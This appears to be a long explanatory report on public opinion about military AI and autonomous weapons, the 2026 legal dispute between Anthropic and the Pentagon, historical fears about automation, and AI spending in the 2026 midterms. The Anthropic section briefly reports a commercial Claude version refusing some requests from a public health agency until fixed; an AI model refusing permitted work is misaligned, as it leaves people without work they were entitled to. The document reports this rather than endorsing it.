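Armed forces reply that a person remains responsible for each strike. An American directive from 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it doesn't specify how long that judgement should take. Officers argue that software can spot a school that a tired analyst would miss, and that slow decisions get soldiers killed. These arguments are reasonable, but faster analysis protects civilians only if armed forces use the time saved to check targets, and Kochavi's figures suggest that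 they use much of it to find more.

### What the polls ask

Early surveys on autonomous weapons gave respondents little context. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed them. Ipsos then ran several international surveys for Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. About 61% of respondents were opposed. Ipsos told them that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications, which may have suggested that something was wrong with the weapons. In the 2020 survey, 66% of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line and 53% said they would be unaccountable.

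Jungherr and colleagues asked about a wider range of uses in January 2026, when Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of AI, which the researchers had chosen to vary in lethality and in how much the machine decides:

| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
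|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Makes suggestions during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using real-time data |
| Acts | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the machine made more of the decisions. An autonomous weapon, the last use in the table, had the least support in every country. People who saw AI in general as beneficial were the most supportive of military AI, and this view mattered more than how hawkish they were.

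Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some of them see it as a strategic necessity. Alternatively, some people may tend to give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about. The nine countries surveyed include neither Ukraine nor Israel, where people have more experience of these weapons.

Many Americans would accept developing autonomous weapons if other countries developed them first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 48% opposed the United States developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" and 39% were in favour. If other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Axios covered the survey in September 2025 in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*.

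In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, 49% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, while 21% favoured deployment, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, the technology policy think tank that the survey was conducted for. In a March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, 75% wanted meaningful human judgement over lethal force. One of the poll's questions asked about safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons together, so a "yes" doesn't show which of the two worried people.

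People seem more open to decision support. Most of the open-ended comments in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) were sceptical of AI in war in general, but when asked specifically about military targeting, more people supported using AI than opposed it.

### What changes people's minds?

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, used two survey experiments to test how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons, one on developing them and the other on using them. Randomly chosen groups read different descriptions. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. People who read that the weapons would protect American troops were much more willing to use them. Opposition was also substantially weaker among people who read that the weapons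 worked better than the alternatives.

Carpenter criticised Horowitz's experiments in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She thought the conditions he chose had biased them in favour of autonomous weapons. He denied this in a reply on the same blog (2016) and pointed out that simpler questions are flawed because someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. That is a good argument for experiments, but an experiment that describes only a weapon's advantages can't show what people would think after hearing both sides.

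CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, presented Americans with arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that restraint could help enemies. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty, with an international agency to enforce it.

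This result is compatible with Gallup's 53%, because a person can prefer that nobody has autonomous weapons and still want their own country to have them if its rivals do. Such a person would be satisfied with a treaty that rivals obeyed, but not with a promise by one country alone.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment on errors and responsibility with 999 Americans in June 2022. They read about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander could attack a suspected training camp with one of two drones. A human pilot chose the target for one drone, and a computer program did so for the other. Randomly chosen groups then read different information about how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents.

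| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No information | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The first figure is from the article, and the others are rough estimates based on its odds ratios. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

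A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. In a separate survey, 300 people who had no information about the risks guessed, on average, that the risk was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on a belief about accuracy that better technology could change.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. Nearly nine in ten of those who read that the risks were equal chose the human pilot, when they should have split about evenly if they cared only about mistakes. About a third still chose the pilot when that meant a much higher risk to civilians. Either these people would accept more deaths to keep a human in charge, or they didn't believe the figures.

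Accountability affected people's choices less than campaigners might expect. Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings, but was no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to choose it. There was limited evidence that concern for human dignity increases opposition.

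That is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos survey, in which two-thirds of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line. People may give a moral reason when a survey offers one, but think first of mistakes when they have to choose between two drones. The volunteers also came from an online platform and differed somewhat from the American population.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

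In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these bans as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking those requests.

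In the autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. The dispute was mainly about who sets the limits, since the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

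Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or possibly treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Government lawyers later took a much narrower position. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated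 to the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Briefly's *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No. 1 on app stores* describes OpenAI's contract as less prohibitive and less legally binding than what Anthropic wanted. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract's safeguards "safety theater". He runs a competitor, but some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

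Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the sanctions.

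Lin also found that the law Hegseth used, which Congress passed to deal with sabotage by adversaries, did not cover Anthropic. The company could not alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it voted two to one to uphold it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was concerned that AI models with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's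 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority's concern has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight, and that a supplier able to withhold technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor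 from using Claude in its payroll department.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. Unless a higher court changes either decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but can't impose the wider boycott.

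More Americans sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon. In the Morning Consult poll, taken two days before the sanctions, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access (ITIF (2026)). Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. Republicans were slightly more likely to call it necessary (44%) than overreach (39%).

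After the sanctions, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's and Google's stores, though some people may have downloaded it only because they were curious about a product in the news. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

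### Should countries ban autonomous weapons?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could be more precise than soldiers. A machine doesn't get angry or frightened, and it can hold its fire when unsure because it has no life of its own to protect. *Algorithmic Aversion?* gives the opposing view that no system could yet tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as a person can. AI has become much better at recognising objects since the experiment in 2022, but this helps more with identifying tanks than with judging people. A camera may not capture the details that show whether a man holding a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. A software fault could also cause thousands of weapons to make the same mistake at once.

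One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody may be to blame when they kill civilians. A machine can't stand trial, and punishing a commander for something she could not foresee seems unfair. Defenders of the weapons answer that commanders and programmers would still be responsible if they disregarded the law, just as officers already answer for the soldiers they command. That covers recklessness, but not deaths that occur even though everyone made reasonable decisions. Honest mistakes by soldiers also leave nobody to blame, though a court can at least question the soldier.

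Some opponents would reject even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon. They argue that it violates its victims' dignity because a machine can't understand what it means to kill, so it treats them as data points and leaves them no one to ask for mercy. Critics find this idea of dignity too vague to guide law, and doubt that it matters to victims whether a person or a machine killed them. Artillery crews also often kill people they never see. The disagreement is about values, so better technology won't resolve it.

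Autonomous weapons could help a country deter attacks, but they could also make a conflict more likely to escalate. A country without them might lose to one that has them, which is a reason to build them. But if both sides have them, their machines could respond to each other faster than commanders can intervene, and a false alarm might become a battle. A treaty could reduce both dangers if countries obeyed it. Checking compliance would be difficult because an autonomous drone and a piloted one may differ only in their software.

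The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they can operate. The allegations about Gaza concern software that proposes targets to a human, which even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

### The talks in Geneva

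Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Many hoped that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 would start negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through, 98 countries supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

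The conference did not start negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be legally binding. A group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

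Campaigners could try a forum where no country has a veto, such as the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. A treaty negotiated there would be quicker to agree but would bind only the countries that joined. Russia voted against the resolution and would probably stay out.

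## Were earlier fears about machines borne out?

Many earlier fears about machines came true for the people who held them. Employment recovered overall after earlier waves of automation, but often not for the workers whose trades had disappeared. In early industrial Britain, most workers waited decades to become much better off. Fears about databanks and new weapons are harder to judge, because public objections sometimes stopped what people feared.

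### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they attacked knitting frames of a kind that had existed for two centuries, mainly in protest at low pay and at shoddy goods made by untrained workers. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked new machines that did the same work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The economist Maneschi writes that the public marvelled at machinery while much of the working class saw it as a threat to its livelihood. The croppers were right about their own trade, which had almost vanished a generation later, though "Luddite" is now an insult for someone with an irrational fear of technology.

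The records for cotton are better. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Most displaced spinners soon found other work, because weaving all the cheap yarn required more workers, and weavers' earnings soared. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes two historians who thought this experience had led economists of the day to expect every later machine to be just as painless.

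Weaving turned out very differently. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures, with weekly earnings in old pence:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly earnings | 240 | 99 |
| Number of cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly earnings | 121 | 124 |

Adjusted for prices, the weavers' earnings more than halved in 14 years. Most stayed in the trade anyway, partly because they valued their independence but mostly because the factories were not hiring enough people.

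Power looms can't explain the first part of this fall. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, compared with about 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and its high pay had probably attracted too many people, including former spinners. The power loom did its worst damage after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy with two power looms could produce up to 15 times as much as a weaver at home.

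### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He withdrew this opinion two years later, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he imagined a businessman who pays £13,000 a year in wages, sells food and other necessities worth £15,000, and lives on the £2,000 difference. One year the businessman has half his workers build a machine.

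| | Before | While they build the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The businessman produced half as many necessaries and still took out his £2,000, so he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half of what he had before. He is no worse off himself, so he has no reason to hold back. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

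He did not want the government to discourage machines. He expected cheaper goods to let the owners save more and eventually hire more people, and he thought most inventions spread gradually. He argued that if Britain rejected machines, capital would move abroad and provide no work for British labourers.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers could once earn half their winter income by threshing, which means beating the grain out of its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Between 1830 and 1832, English labourers burned barns, broke machines and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents, now known as the Swing riots after the fictitious "Captain Swing".

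Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify parishes with threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes and 13.6% of the others. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread (7.6% against 5.5%), but summer unemployment was not. One would expect this pattern if the machines were taking winter work.

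Parishes with machines might have been restless for other reasons, so the economists also compared parishes by their soil. Heavy clay suited wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and the soil predated the riots. This comparison confirmed the link but produced a suspiciously large effect of about six extra riots per machine, up from 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The records missed many machines, which would make the simpler figure too low, but wheat-growing parishes may also have differed in other ways. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many riots they caused.

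Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, probably because labourers there could leave for other jobs. The riots may also have delayed mechanisation. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots, though the abstract of the published article leaves this out. Courts passed 252 death sentences against rioters, and the authorities carried out 19 of them.

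### How long did British workers wait?

Weavers and threshers were a minority, and workers as a whole could still have gained from machines. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and adjusted wages by 123%, but anyone who had started work in 1780 was dead or very old by 1840. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profitable, and that wages began to grow along with output once owners had built up enough capital by reinvesting their profits.

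Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes part of this account. Using newer estimates of output, he finds that output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by about 12%. He also finds that workers' share of national income hardly changed. Allen adjusts wages for the cost of what workers bought, such as food and rent, while Crafts calculates workers' share using the prices of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper.

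Crafts makes a good case on labour's share, since he used price data that Allen did not have. But workers had to live on what their wages would buy, and both economists find that this improved very little over half a century or more. Crafts mentions two rival wage series that show rises of 35% and 47% between 1780 and 1840, but he sees no good reason to prefer them. If he is right that early industrial productivity grew slowly, the period is also a poor guide to a technology that raises productivity quickly.

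Acemoglu and Johnson think politics also delayed the recovery. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. They argue that wages improved once industry had created many new kinds of work and workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. If they are right, the later recovery was partly a result of workers' protests, so it doesn't show that the protests were unnecessary.

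### Keynes and the automation scare of the 1960s

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. In his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* he called this problem temporary and predicted that in a hundred years people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week. Unemployment soon passed 20% in Britain and the United States, but mostly because spending had collapsed, and it disappeared when governments spent heavily on the Second World War. Keynes was roughly right about incomes, but full-time employees still work more than twice as many hours as he expected.

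The fear returned in America as factories and offices installed computers. In March 1964 a group of scientists, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights. The signatories expected computers and self-regulating machines to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They thought jobs would no longer be a reliable way to distribute income, so they wanted everyone to have a right to an income.

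Congress set up a national commission on automation in 1964. Its members, including the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, reported in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not the need for work, and that unemployment depended mostly on total spending. Events supported their conclusions. A large tax cut and then the Vietnam War raised spending, and unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966. By 2000, about twice as many Americans had jobs as in 1964.

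The commission thought displaced workers would need help. It recommended a minimum income for families and 500,000 public jobs, but Congress enacted neither at the time. American coal mines employed more than 400,000 people in 1950 and fewer than 200,000 ten years later, because of new machinery and competition from oil and gas. Many mining towns in Appalachia stayed poor for decades. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who neither work nor look for work has grown from about 3% in the mid-1960s to over 10% in recent years. Economists disagree about how much machines contributed. Whatever the cause, such a loss would not have shown up in total employment, because millions of women were taking paid jobs.

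### What happened to the telephone operators?

The clearest evidence on who loses when machines replace workers comes from telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2% of working American women did this job. Over the next 20 years AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the national network.

Cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges at different times, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with local employment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences to estimate the effects of automation. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the economists used family trees compiled by genealogists to follow operators from one census to the next.

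After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at all than they would have been without the change. Operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain.

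The next generation of young women did much better. They were as likely to have a job as before, and many became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who were suddenly available. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers needed these workers less.

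Two differences make this precedent less reassuring about AI. Operators were a small part of the workforce, so other industries could fairly easily absorb the young people who would otherwise have taken those jobs. And in the payroll data on AI, young people entering exposed occupations have lost ground while experienced workers have not, the reverse of what happened to the operators. Even if new entrants adapt best when a single job disappears, they may find it harder when employers stop hiring beginners in many occupations at once.

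The telephone operators' jobs also disappeared slowly across the country, though suddenly in each town. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 19th century, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explores why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work. Each exchange needed new equipment and every customer needed a new telephone, whereas an office that adopts AI can often use the computers it already has.

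### The databank that Congress stopped

In 1965 a committee of social scientists asked the American government to build a National Data Center. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data on some 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee wanted the data for research, not for files on individuals. But a consultant the government hired to plan the centre wrote that linking records was "the paramount need". Critics had reason to worry even if the planners were sincere, because a computer that can link a person's tax and health records for statistics can also link them for a police file.

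At hearings in 1966, some members of Congress treated the centre as what Time called a "computerized fact vampire". History News Network's *The End of Privacy Began in the 1960s* notes that the people worried about privacy included civil rights leaders and student activists whom the FBI was already watching. Official statistics had also been misused before, when the Census Bureau in 1942 supplied neighbourhood figures that helped the army remove Japanese Americans to camps.

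The government abandoned the plan in 1968, according to DatacenterDynamics. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after the Watergate scandal had given Americans another reason to distrust officials with secret files. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Zang, 2024) traces the law to five principles: federal agencies should be open about the records they keep, let people see their own records, limit the information they collect, restrict how they use and disclose it, and manage it properly.

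Zang argues that exceptions and narrow court rulings later gutted the Act. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), for example, the Supreme Court ruled that a person whose data the government had wrongly disclosed had to prove actual damages to claim the $1,000 minimum compensation. Zang thinks the ideas behind the law did better abroad, where they influenced data protection in Europe and parts of Asia. The American hearings may well have contributed to those protections, though Sweden passed a national data law a year before the Act.

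The objectors stopped a central data store and won some rights, but they did not stop the linking of records. Kraus describes how later technology let agencies share and combine data without a central store. The Privacy Act also covers only federal agencies, not the private companies that now collect much of the data. The fear of the 1960s was therefore more premature than mistaken. Immigration agents, for example, have access to over a billion face images.

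### Blinding lasers, landmines and bombs from balloons

Countries have sometimes banned a weapon before armies came to depend on it. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage soldiers' eyes, and the American army was about to buy a laser system that could do the same. The Red Cross had brought together eye specialists and military experts to study the injuries, and campaigners publicised their findings. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban that September. In October, countries agreed to prohibit lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They reached that agreement by consensus, under the convention whose consensus rule Russia used in 2026 to block negotiations on autonomous weapons.

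Armed forces lost little through the ban on blinding lasers. Few had any, and they could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. Every army also had soldiers of its own who might be blinded. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since, but the campaigners had reason to worry, because the weapon was already on sale when they objected.

Landmines were a much harder case, because armies had laid them by the million. Surgeons and aid workers could show the public what the mines did to farmers and children years after a war. When talks under the consensus rule produced only restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a ban separately, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives still fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to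 fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before new wars pushed the number up again. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

Countries can abandon a weapons ban as the weapon becomes more useful. In 1899 countries agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers refused to renew it in 1907, as aircraft were improving, and bombing from the air later killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War.

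Autonomous weapons are less like blinding lasers than campaigners might wish, because armed forces in Ukraine already find autonomy useful and a ban would require them to give up an advantage. The landmine treaty is a more realistic model, but evidence from hospitals helped to win it. Doctors can't document the harm from autonomous drones in the same way, because the wounds look the same as those from piloted drones.

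### Is past recovery evidence about AI?

People often argue that predictions of mass unemployment from machines have always been wrong over the past two centuries, so they are probably wrong about AI too. The strength of this argument depends on why employment recovered. Displaced spinners took up weaving, and young women who might have become telephone operators became typists. In both cases there was other work that people could learn and machines could not yet do.

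Suppose there are two possible explanations. One is that economies always find enough work for people, whatever machines can do. The other is that they find it only while people remain better or cheaper than machines at a large share of tasks. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the historical evidence on the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of past recoveries under the first ÷ their probability under the second)

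Both explanations predict that employment would recover after the power loom and the dial telephone, so the ratio is close to one and the odds barely change. More such examples would not help much. Past recoveries are good evidence against the idea that any large wave of automation causes permanent unemployment, but they are weak evidence about machines that can do most mental work. Ricardo recognised this limit. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, he wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work.

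Horses are the standard example of demand for labor that recovered after mechanization but later collapsed. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the 19th century, yet the number of American horses grew because they were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. Engines later took over the remaining work, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares in the companies that make the machines and pay one another for services. This gives them ways to keep an income, though not necessarily a job.

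Precedent is useful mainly as a warning about forecasts. *The Triple Revolution* argued in 1964 that computers were different from earlier machines, and it greatly overestimated the computers of the time. People who now say the same about AI could be making a similar mistake about how quickly it will spread, though today's models already write software and draft contracts, which no computer could do in 1964.

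Occupations where AI can already do most of the tasks offer a more direct test than the history of weaving. Software developers' share of employment has risen recently, which is some evidence for continued recovery. But the rise covers one year in one occupation, and the number of handloom weavers also grew while their earnings collapsed.

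## Did distrust of AI change the 2026 American elections?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Most of the Republicans backed by AI money in close races lost. Voters also restricted data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, almost everywhere the question was on the ballot.

Voters clearly rejected data centres in the local votes. AI may also have tipped a few close races, but it probably did not decide who controls Congress. Voters were angry about President Trump and the cost of living, and would have removed many of the same Republicans anyway.

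### Two AI lobbies with opposite aims

The AI industry's money went mostly through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

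Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. "AI money" in a headline can therefore mean money for or against regulation.

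The AI industry spent about $80 million on the elections. Some headlines give $250 million, but that total includes $170 million that White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes to the cryptocurrency industry. White's own tracker shows a similar AI total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The original donors are not always easy to identify. The Intercept found that Leading the Future routed over $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

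### The primary that cost $21 million

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Those figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million, perhaps because the two counts cover different affiliated groups.

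Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, while Public First had backed him, and he lost despite having almost twice as much AI money on his side. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. The network could have attacked his AI bill instead if it had thought that voters shared its view of AI regulation.

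After New York, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and attributes this to the industry's unpopularity. But any super PAC has reason to spend in safe seats, because backing a sure winner may earn it goodwill in Congress.

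### How candidates did in the close races

*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and five governorships. NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. These are election-night figures, so the certified results may differ slightly.

The table shows AI groups' spending on races that turned out to be competitive, with figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. All the candidates named are Republicans.

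| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
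| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |
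| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Marshall lost |

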